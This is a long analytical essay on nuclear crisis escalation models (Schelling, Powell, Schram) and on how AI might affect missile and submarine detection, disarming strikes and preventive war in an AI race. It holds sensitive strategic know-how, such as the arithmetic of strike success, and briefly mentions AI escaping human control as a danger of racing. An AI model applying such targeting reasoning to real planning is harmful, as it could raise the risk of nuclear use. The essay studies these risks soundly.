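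Doubt about the other side's motives can also undo the argument from the last turn. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders do not know whether the other side would attack a peaceful rival. With the invented costs from 0 to 9, an 11% chance that it would was enough to make everyone attack. The leaders also choose at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does. A real crisis falls between taking turns and choosing simultaneously, because satellites let each side watch the other, but with delays and gaps.

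Loss of control matters most in a long crisis. Suppose that at each turn there is a 10% chance that the rival will launch by mistake or without authorisation, and that a rational player attacks if the overall chance of such a launch is above 50%, the threshold in Schelling's example. If the rival has six turns left, the overall chance is 47%, and the player waits. If it has seven, the chance is 52%, and whoever moves first attacks at once.

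## Models of escalation by chance

In the last example, two governments could only react to the chance of a mistaken launch, but governments can also exploit that chance. If A can retaliate after any attack, B cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over the strait, because it would be destroying itself, but it can credibly threaten to take steps that might start one, such as putting its missile crews on alert close to the fighting. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Later theorists built on this idea with models in which each side can raise or lower the rate at which nuclear war breaks out, but neither fully controls it.

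### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but the hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. At high speed they might crash at any moment, which frightens the hitchhiker, but they probably won't crash in the next few seconds, so the driver is willing to take the risk. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no credible threat.

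Schelling also worked out how large the risk must be. Let A gain 1 by seizing the strait and lose X in a nuclear war, and count leaving the strait alone as 0. If B creates a probability π that seizing it leads to nuclear war, A can expect (1 − π) − πX, which is below zero when

π > 1/(1 + X).

A 5% risk is enough to deter A if X is 19, and a 0.1% risk is enough if X is 999.

B has good reason not to threaten a much higher risk, because A might misread the threat or be unable to stop its own forces. Suppose B gains 1 if A holds back, gets 0 if A takes the strait without a nuclear war, and loses 19 if there is one. If there is a 20% chance that A will go ahead whatever B threatens, threatening a 5% risk of war is worth 0.61 to B on average. Threatening certain war is worth −3, so B would do better to make no threat.

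Schelling applied this reasoning to limited war. Strategists had described American troops in Europe as a trip wire that would set off all-out war if Soviet forces touched it. He pictured instead a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of all-out war rises as the attacker crosses each one. The attacker can stop at any point, and the defender has not committed itself to suicide if it has misjudged the attacker. But a government cannot raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping the war under control, such as introducing new weapons or widening the area of fighting.

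A state that runs such a risk and avoids war learns very little about how large the risk was. If every crisis carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, there would still be about a 51% chance of getting through 13 crises without one.

The doubts about 1914 also apply to these models. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* recounts the historian Marc Trachtenberg's objection that the theory of inadvertent war rests largely on one reading of that crisis. If leaders rarely lose control of events, brinkmanship has much less risk to exploit. But the objection is about the size of the risk, and even a tiny risk can deter when the possible loss is enormous. There have been too few crises to show whether the real chance is closer to one in twenty or one in a thousand.

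### The trade-off between power and risk

In the usual account of brinkmanship, the balance of conventional forces hardly matters because the contest is over who will tolerate more risk. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) added a trade-off that leaders have faced in some real crises. More troops and aircraft improve a challenger's chance of winning but also make the crisis more likely to escalate out of control. In the model, the challenger chooses how much force to bring, and the defender chooses how much nuclear risk goes with each amount.

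A hypothetical example shows how the trade-off can lead to restraint. A challenger gains 1 by winning and loses 20 if the war turns nuclear. A small, medium or large force gives it a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning, with a 0.3%, 1.25% or 2.8% risk of nuclear war. Subtracting the expected nuclear loss from the expected gain gives the three options values of 0.19, 0.25 and 0.19, so the challenger sends the medium force. If all three risks double, the values become 0.13, 0 and −0.37, and the challenger sends the small force. The nuclear risk it runs falls from 1.25% to 0.6%, even though every option has become more dangerous.

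Powell found a similar shift in the full model, where a sharper trade-off makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. He also found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the dispute.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) describes four ways to limit the risk of a conventional operation: confining it to an area, sparing certain targets, using fewer forces and finishing quickly. The operation must still be strong enough to inflict a defeat, or the other side can stand firm. Opportunities for this kind of coercion should therefore be rare. When A bombed radars that B used for nuclear warning, it stayed within a small area but hit a target it would have done better to spare.

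### How the length of a war changes the risk

In Powell's model, more force always means more risk. Schram points out in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) that a large force may also end a war sooner, leaving less time for something to go wrong. He adds in the appendix that a government would struggle to prove it had made its nuclear forces more dangerous, and would be tempted to bluff. A rival can see troops more easily than it can see such a change.

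Schram builds the model from hazard rates, each of which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The war ends in a nuclear exchange at rate n, and in a conventional victory for one side or the other at rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets the general pace of war. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as either side becomes sure to win, so a war between evenly matched sides tends to last longer than a lopsided one. Most of the statistical studies Schram cites support this pattern, though he notes that it doesn't always hold.

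Whichever ending comes first decides the outcome. The chance that it is the nuclear one is therefore its share of the combined rate:

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

If α is 1 and n is 0.1 (invented values, with time measured in years), an evenly matched war ends conventionally at a rate of 4 and in a nuclear exchange at a rate of 0.1. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore 0.1/4.1, or 2.4%.

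| War | Nuclear rate | Conventional rate | Average length | Chance of a nuclear ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (p = 0.5) | 0.1 | 4 | 2.9 months | 2.4% |
| Lopsided (p = 0.9) | 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 months | 0.9% |
| Even, n doubled | 0.2 | 4 | 2.9 months | 4.8% |
| Even, α halved | 0.1 | 2 | 5.7 months | 4.8% |
| Even, n and α both doubled | 0.2 | 8 | 1.5 months | 2.4% |

Schram expects n to be higher when the two sides are more prone to accidents, have larger arsenals, let junior commanders or automated systems make launch decisions, fight near important nuclear sites, or use tactical nuclear weapons. A new technology might raise n in one of these ways and also speed up the war. If it doubles both n and the pace of the war, each day of fighting is twice as dangerous but the war lasts half as long, so the risk stays at 2.4%. If it doubles the pace but triples n, the risk rises to 3.6%.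 We therefore can't tell whether a technology makes a war more likely to turn nuclear just from knowing that it causes more accidents per day.

This result depends on n and α being separate. Schram acknowledges in a footnote that rapid decision-making or a larger opening attack might raise the risk of escalation, and leaves both possibilities to future research. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the model to faster weapons and faster advice, because hurried people plausibly make more mistakes.

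### When nuclear risk deters

Schram's model also covers whether a war starts. The defender first chooses how strongly to arm, the challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then decides whether to fight or give way. Deterrence requires that the defender be willing to fight, or the challenger will ignore its army, and that the challenger expect to lose more from war than it gains. If each side gains v from winning, loses c from a year of fighting and loses N from a nuclear exchange, the defender will fight when p is at least 1 − αv/(c + nN). The challenger will hold back when p is at least αv/(c + nN).

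The table shows this calculation for prizes worth 16 and 6, with α = 1, c = 10 and N = 100.

| Prize | n | Defender will fight if p is at least | Challenger holds back if p is at least | Needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

When both sides care a great deal about the dispute, more nuclear risk deters the challenger, and the defender can rely on a smaller army. When neither cares much, the added risk mainly discourages the defender, which then needs a larger army before it will resist. Schram suggests that this is why nuclear risk helped the West protect West Germany, but that it would have been of little use in Vietnam, where a greater danger of nuclear war might have made the United States less willing to fight.

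More nuclear risk also makes war less likely in this model. For the prize worth 16, both sides are willing to fight if the defender's chance of winning is between 20% and 80%. Doubling n narrows that range to between 47% and 53%. But some of these wars are avoided because the defender gives way, so peace may mean losing the disputed territory.

Faster wars could be harder to deter. If α and n both double, the chance that an even war turns nuclear stays the same, but Schram's formula for the challenger gives a requirement of 32/30 for the larger prize. That is more than 100%, so no defending army could deter the challenge, because the war would end before it did the challenger enough harm. This assumes that the harm from a year of fighting stays at 10. If faster weapons also did their damage twice as fast, the requirement would stay at 80%. Technology that shortens wars could therefore cause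 more of them if it also reduces the total damage, but it would leave deterrence unchanged if the total damage stayed the same.

Once a defender expects to fight, nuclear risk gives it a reason to make the war decisive, by sending either much more force or much less. Schram uses this to help explain the size of the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and of India's deployment in Kashmir in 2019, neither of which fits the idea that nuclear danger always leads to restraint. In his model, a determined defender can also prove its resolve peacefully, by paying for an army that a less determined one would not think worth the money. In Powell's model, the defender signals resolve by raising nuclear risk. That risk hurts the defender only if war breaks out, so the signal can be believable only if war sometimes does.

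Schram's model leaves out a good deal. Only the defender chooses how much to arm, and some of the results might not hold if the challenger did too. Neither side can change course or stop once the fighting begins. The model also assumes that neither would launch nuclear weapons deliberately, which restricts it to disputes that don't threaten a state's existence. It doesn't cover the Cuban Missile Crisis, where the danger arose without a conventional war. Finally, n stays constant throughout the fighting, whereas in the invented crisis A's attack on the radars would have raised it suddenly.

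### One alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

The value of n depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely a leader is to launch in response to one, so a change in either changes n. With one serious false alarm per year of fighting and a 10% chance that it leads to a launch, n is 0.1. The equipment largely determines how often alarms occur. How a leader interprets an alarm depends on how likely an attack already seemed.

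A warning system might detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without one. In a deep peace, the chance of an attack on a given night might be one in a million. In a billion such nights there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about a million false alarms. The chance that any given alarm signaled a real attack would therefore be only about 0.1%, and the officer on duty should assume that the equipment has malfunctioned.

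In a severe crisis, the leader might put the chance of attack that night at 1%. Over 100,000 such nights, there would be 1,000 attacks, 990 correct alarms and 99 false alarms. The same alarm would now mean about a 91% chance of attack. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the new evidence. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as on a quiet night, so it multiplies the odds of attack by 990.

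The leader in this example is reasoning correctly from a belief that may be wrong. With a strike threshold of 60%, the alarm would justify a strike if the leader had thought an attack just 0.15% likely beforehand. A rumour or a misread troop movement could easily make a leader that suspicious. An equipment fault can therefore lead a fearful leader to launch deliberately, without anyone panicking or miscalculating.

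A second sensor can help expose a false alarm. If a radar is as accurate as the satellite and their errors are independent, the chance of a real attack in the crisis falls from 91% to 9% when the radar detects nothing. In the invented crisis, A had destroyed the radars, so B's leader was left with the 91% estimate. On the peaceful night, alarms from both sensors would still mean only about an even chance of a real attack. That chance would be lower if a single cause could fool both sensors at once.

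### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

Schelling, Powell and Schram mostly describe states that would never choose nuclear war, but a leader who sees a 91% chance of attack might well choose it. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald argue that scholars disagree about how dangerous crises are partly because they have different kinds of crisis in mind. Bell and Macdonald sort crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and by how far leaders can control escalation.

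| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentive to go first | Staircase | Firestorm |
| Weak incentive to go first | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship |

The incentive can come from an unequal balance of forces or from a strategy of threatening early nuclear use to stop a conventional attack. Bell and Macdonald count the incentive only if at least one leader perceives it. They use "control" to mean that leaders consciously decide how far to escalate, so even a controlled crisis could end in nuclear war.

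In a staircase crisis, leaders might deliberately escalate to nuclear use. In a brinkmanship crisis, neither side wants to use nuclear weapons, and the danger comes from accidents and confusion. A firestorm crisis carries both dangers, and the fight over the strait had become one by the time B's leader received the alarm. Stability-instability crises are the safest, since neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first and leaders stay in control of events.

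Bell and Macdonald apply the scheme to the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, the 2017 Doklam standoff between China and India, and the tension between the United States and North Korea. A crisis is easier to classify afterwards than while it is happening, because leaders tend not to learn how much control they had until they lose it. Bell and Macdonald cite Benoît Pelopidas, who disputes that nuclear crises can ever be controllable.

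### Whether nuclear danger prevents smaller wars

The stability-instability paradox is the argument that safety from nuclear war makes smaller wars more likely. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart made the point in 1954, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder developed it in the following decade. If two states can each retaliate after any attack, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war, so both feel freer to fight a conventional one.

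Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two readings of the paradox. In the "red-line" reading, fear of nuclear war reliably limits conflict, so states can fight below that limit with little risk. In the "brinkmanship" reading, states start small conflicts because the danger of losing control helps them win concessions. Johnson favours the second reading and doubts that the limit exists. He cites Jervis's analogy that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would just go faster, and he expects AI in nuclear command systems to have the same effect. His evidence is two fictional scenarios about Taiwan, which can show that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is.

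Trager and Matthew Kroenig's model, in which states avoid conventional wars that could turn nuclear, gives the paradox a formal basis. Once a conventional war begins, both sides decide at the same moment whether to launch, so a first-strike incentive on one side gives the other a reason to fire too. The result holds only if each side understands the other's incentives correctly. A government that wrongly thought its rival's missiles were safe from a first strike could enter a war that it would avoid in the model.

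Kroenig and Trager also tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could reach the other with nuclear weapons. Stable pairs had a military dispute in 10% of years, compared with 4% for unstable pairs. After adjusting for distance, trade and other influences, they estimated that stability raised the yearly chance of a dispute from 0.05% to 0.5%. The pattern remained when they left out the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan pairs. But there were only 46 disputes, and these included threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The margins of error around the two estimates overlap widely, so the data support the direction of the effect better than its size.

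Powell's finding that instability makes low-level conflict more likely need not contradict this, because the two models define instability differently. In Kroenig and Trager's model, instability means that a state would gain by striking first, while in Powell's it means that each increase in military force brings a larger increase in the risk of losing control. A network of sensors that could find hidden missiles would create the first kind of instability, and an unreliable warning system would create the second. The data on disputes measure only whether states could retaliate, so they can't be used to test whether a greater danger of accidents keeps the peace.

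Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that the paradox can reverse when nuclear war starts by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets heavier. A state with the stronger army may then hold back for fear that a large battle could lead to nuclear war. Its weaker rival, expecting this, has more reason to start a fight. They think such cases are probably exceptions, but do not test how common they are.

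## AI and the incentive to move first

Satellites and other sensors already collect more information about nuclear forces than human analysts can examine, and AI could help them find targets in more of it. A government that could destroy its rival's whole arsenal would have far less to fear from striking first, and in a crisis both sides would know this. A government may also prefer to fight while it can still win if it expects its rival's lead in AI to grow into lasting superiority.

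### Finding missiles on land

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move often and hide in tunnels or under netting. To find them, an attacker can combine photographs, radar images and intercepted radio signals, then use software trained on known launchers to pick out likely matches. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that machine learning already helps with much of the first sorting of American satellite images. Much US targeting, both nuclear and conventional, relies on those images.

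The software can help an attacker without giving a launcher's exact position. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy explained that in most published models the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If faster analysis and faster missiles cut the delay to 15 minutes, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. Driving twice as fast would restore the original area.

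Ordinary photographs are of limited use because optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that satellites get these conditions over land about 30% of the time. Using a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that all four would have been visible at once for only 64 of 8,760 hours.

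Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, but they used to cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 of them would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and would image a given area only 20–40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each surveys about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs would have, so continuous coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. A constellation that large now seems more plausible, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 working communications satellites in orbit by April 2024.

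More images help only if the software can tell launchers from everything else on the road. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 200,000 similar trucks, and a program recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes 0.1% of the trucks for launchers. It flags 99 launchers and 200 trucks, so the attacker has to hit 299 targets, and the missile on the launcher it missed still survives. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like a common truck from the outside. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have shown the difference.

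AI can also help states hide their mobile missiles. It could generate fake radio traffic for hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters to broadcast around each real one. Other defences, such as netting over roads, radar jammers and landlines in place of radio, need no AI. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that scholars implicitly assume states will operate their mobile missiles badly, and so vastly underestimate how hard the missiles are to track.

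### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so submarine hunters mostly listen. This is difficult because only low-frequency sound travels far, the oceans are growing noisier as shipping increases, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and underwater drones that would mean little separately. The hunted side could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors and ships help protect them.

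In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects large constellations of radar and laser satellites to expose submarines. Fetter and Sankaran's figures give reason to doubt that the radar would work. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, so cheaper satellites would not detect it either. Pimpale acknowledges that the lasers would need clear weather and that only underwater drones could follow a submarine consistently. Most such drones cannot operate for long or communicate covertly over long distances.

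The Cold War gives reason for caution about these limits. Press says in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that the United States at times trailed every Soviet submarine, while Western experts assured the public that both sides' submarines were practically invulnerable. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at tracking submarines than people realise, but doubts that its tracking could ever have supported a disarming strike. The Soviet government often didn't know how exposed its submarines were. A rival today could find it just as hard to detect a breakthrough in analysing sonar recordings.

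### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Finding most of an arsenal is very different from finding all of it. Suppose B has 100 launchers with one missile each, and destroying one launcher doesn't change A's chance of destroying another.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

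If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 launchers, and each outcome is independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. At least one launcher would almost certainly survive. Small arsenals are much more exposed. If the rival has only ten launchers, the attacker has about a 60% chance of destroying them all.

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. If A's interceptors stop 80% of the missiles that survive, only 1% of B's original missiles get through on average, and the chance that none get through rises from 0.6% to 37%. Press thinks better radars are making this kind of defence possible for the first time. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are more doubtful, because B can add decoys to its missiles more cheaply than A can add interceptors.

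Missile silos don't move, so the attacker's difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. Press calculates that two American Minuteman warheads would have had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, and would have about a 96% chance now. Greater accuracy also lets attackers aim a third warhead at the same silo with less risk that one explosion will ruin the next warhead. If warheads miss independently of one another, adding a third per silo raises the chance of destroying one silo from about 96% to about 99%, and the chance of destroying all 100 silos in a group of that size from about 2% to about 45%.

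An attacker must succeed against every kind of weapon a state has. If B also has eight submarines at sea and A has a 95% chance of sinking each, A has a 66% chance of sinking all eight. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If A also has a 90% chance of destroying all the launchers and a 45% chance of destroying all the silos, its chance of destroying all three forces is only 27%.

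All these figures assume that failures are independent, but in practice they probably would not be. If a kind of camouflage works against A's software at one site, it may work at every site. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the software can detect launchers despite B's camouflage, in which case A destroys each one with probability 99.9%, and a 10% chance that it cannot, in which case the probability is only 51%. On average A still destroys 95% of the launchers, but its chance of destroying all 100 is now 81% instead of 0.6%. There is also a 10% chance that about half of them survive, whereas with independent failures the chance of more than ten surviving was only about 1%.

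An adviser who tells a leader that the system is "95% effective" has therefore left out the most important information, which testing is unlikely to supply. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state may never practise its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so its rival cannot be confident that software trained on peacetime data would work in a war. No one can rehearse a real attack on another country's arsenal, either.

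Leaders may also disagree about how close to perfect a first strike has to be. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured what strategists call damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes this view may be tempted to strike first even if the strike would fall well short of perfect, because destroying part of the rival's arsenal would still reduce its own losses.

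### The argument over the hunters' advantage

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Press has since complained, fairly, that sceptics examine each sensor separately, when a real search would use many together. Three sensors that each have a 70% chance of spotting a launcher have a 97% chance between them if their failures are independent. But one trick that defeats all three, such as putting the launcher in a tunnel, brings the combined chance back towards 70% or lower.

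Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he also thinks some search problems may be too complex for even extremely advanced AI to solve. Winter-Levy would not go that far, but stresses that the attacker needs near certainty about submarines, launchers and silos at once, while the defender only has to create doubt, often with cheap equipment.

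The doubters have the better argument about large and varied arsenals. Even Press thinks a state can still build a survivable force if it mixes mobile and hardened weapons. His case that arsenals are vulnerable is stronger for states with few weapons, or with only one kind. He also points out that precise conventional weapons can increasingly destroy nuclear targets, so a treaty that cuts both sides' nuclear warheads equally may leave fewer targets without removing the conventional weapons that threaten them.

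Pimpale replies that expense, not physics, has prevented disarming strikes. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender must spend to stop them. He expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the leading AI country's military hardware costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If its interceptors cost a tenth as much as before, or less, that country could outbuild a rival whose costs had stayed the same.

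The company accounts Pimpale cites don't by themselves support a tenfold fall in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and administration are roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also need large savings in production, which includes materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper too, and that much factory work is really engineering. He may be right, but with only a threefold saving, the $10 million interceptor would still cost over $3 million, more than the missile it has to stop.

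Cyberattacks are harder to assess. AI could help an attacker find weaknesses in a rival's command network and delay the order to retaliate while the attacker's missiles are in flight. But the attacker could not test the cyberattack on the real network without risking discovery, and the rival might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Some states have also prepared to retaliate even if their leaders cannot give the order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

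### How a mistaken belief can do harm

B can become dangerous just by believing it is vulnerable, even if it is not. If B overestimates A's sensors, it will overestimate what it could lose by waiting, which lowers its strike threshold. It will also have more reason to think that A is planning an attack. Press notes that even people who doubt AI's value to the side hunting for weapons concede that commanders will feel less sure their own weapons would survive.

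A frightened state can protect its missiles in ways that make a war by mistake more likely. The *Introduction* to the roundtable in which Gavin's and Horowitz's essays appeared lists several, including launching on warning and giving field commanders authority to fire in case an attack cuts them off. Winter-Levy adds that launchers driven faster will have more accidents. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green 2019) argues that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate are also the most likely to accept risky automation. Horowitz has since extended the argument to beliefs about how fast AI is progressing. None of these reactions requires A to have a working system for finding missiles, so exaggerated claims by a vendor or a general could trigger them.

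Good surveillance can also turn a state's precautions into a reason for its rival to attack. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state able to see its rival preparing to disperse its missiles may want to strike before the missiles leave their bases. In the invented crisis, B's launchers were easiest to hit in the hours before they reached the forest. If A's software had recognised the preparations in the garrisons, A's generals would have known that they were about to lose their best chance to hit the launchers.

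The same technology can calm both sides. Frequent images of a rival's bases can show that nothing unusual is happening and reduce guesswork about hidden weapons. Large groups of small satellites can also carry warning sensors and communications that are harder to destroy than a few big ones. Whether AI surveillance is reassuring depends partly on how each side uses it. Satellites that check for an attack once an hour provide much of that reassurance, but targeting a moving launcher requires almost continuous tracking.

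### Attacking before the balance shifts

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. B has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but A's progress in AI will reduce that to 30% in the second period. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the prize. If B fights now, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4.

In the first period, A can offer B at most the whole prize, worth 1. In the second, A only has to offer B what B could then get by fighting, which is 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1. B can therefore get at most 1.1 from peace, less than it expects from attacking first, so it attacks. Neither side has misjudged the other, and B may not fear an attack at all.

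A could prevent this war by promising to leave B slightly more than 0.4 in the second period, if B believed the promise. A would also do better, keeping nearly 0.6 instead of the 0.2 it could expect if B attacked. But A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and B knows this. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit not to use its artificial general intelligence (AGI) to dominate its rivals. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking.

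Nuclear weapons seem to remove B's reason to attack. If war costs 2 instead of 0.2, fighting is worth −0.4, and B would do better to give up the prize without a fight. In this example, B prefers war only when it costs less than 0.6. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue more broadly that as long as states can retaliate, even a large economic and technological lead will not let one impose its will on another, as the United States has found with North Korea.

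This reply depends on what B thinks it would lose by falling behind. Suppose B believes that A's superiority might mean permanent domination, which B counts as a loss of 3. If B is certain that peace would lead to domination, peace is worth at most −2. Fighting is worth −1, even though the war itself counts as a loss of 2, because it gives B an 80% chance of avoiding domination. B prefers war once it thinks the chance of domination under peace is above about 67%. The numbers are invented, but they show how claims that the winner of an AI race will rule the world could be dangerous even if they are false, since a rival that believes them has a reason to attack.

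Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments hold this belief firmly enough yet. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and many may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But a government might take the risk if it saw that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. They add that an AI race could make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

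People who favour an AI race often see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a game in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. The two authors object that racing endangers everyone, including through preventive war and AI that escapes human control. If those dangers reduce each side's payoff by 1.5 whenever anyone races, a side that races alone gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. The game is then a stag hunt, in which a side races only if it expects the other to.

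Much then depends on what each government thinks the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. They advise the United States to put safety first, both alone and with others. This is sensible if they are right about China. But if China is racing in secret, racing in return still has a higher revised payoff (0.5) than holding back (−1.5), so following the advice requires some way to check what China is doing.

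### Deterring dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to discourage a race. They argue that states can deter a rival from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on the computers that train AI to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

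If the threat worked, it would weaken the motive for preventive war. In the example where war costs 0.2, B attacks because its chance of winning will fall to 30%. If sabotage, or the fear of it, kept that chance at 80%, B could get as much as 1.6 from peace, compared with 1.4 from fighting. Peace could still give B more than fighting as long as its chance of winning stayed above 60%.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued soon afterwards that mutual sabotage probably won't work. One difficulty is that B has to know when to act, because, as Pimpale notes, sabotage becomes useless once the rival has trained a sufficiently capable system. Winter-Levy points out that a state could watch its rival build a new satellite constellation or missile defence system, but might not be able to see a sudden improvement in the rival's software for analysing intelligence. Rendall and colleagues also think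 it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a state relying on sabotage must act before its rival has harmed it, on uncertain evidence, and perhaps repeatedly as the rival rebuilds. A state threatening nuclear retaliation can wait for an unmistakable attack, and its threat succeeds if it is never carried out. When cyberattacks fail, the sabotaging state's next option is to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, which Pimpale thinks would probably start a war. A training run can also fail by chance, through an ordinary fault, and a government expecting sabotage might blame its rival.

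A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that each side devotes to military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign one, since only the laggard stands to gain. But in the two-period example the leader gains too, because a binding promise saves it from attack while it is still weak. Checking compliance is the harder problem. Inspectors could count satellites and interceptors, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

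## How AI may affect perception, time and judgement

Even if every arsenal stayed safe from a disarming strike, AI could change what leaders believe about each other and how long they have to act on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers focus too much on the fear that AI will launch nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said they will keep humans in control of nuclear use. But a president who decides alone relies on what officers and intelligence agencies tell him, and they increasingly rely on software. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in this wider chain of people and software may give leaders false confidence in their information.

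### Posen's three causes

Johnson argues that AI could worsen all three of Posen's causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine.

Johnson connects the security dilemma to a paradox of depending on digital networks. An army that relies on them fights better with them and much worse without them, so its enemy gains a great deal by attacking them first. If both armies depend on networks, both have a reason to attack early, even if neither has a better weapon. Exaggeration adds to the fear. Johnson finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they cite outdated or inaccurate projections of US budgets and plans.

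The "fog of war", the confusion that surrounds any fighting, makes it harder for commanders to control their own units and to tell an attack from a defensive move. It also makes them more afraid of a surprise attack. Johnson expects AI to worsen this confusion by giving leaders more information, faster and of lower quality. The same tools could also reduce it. For example, software that kept an accurate record of where a state's bombers were heading could help its government keep them away from sensitive targets.

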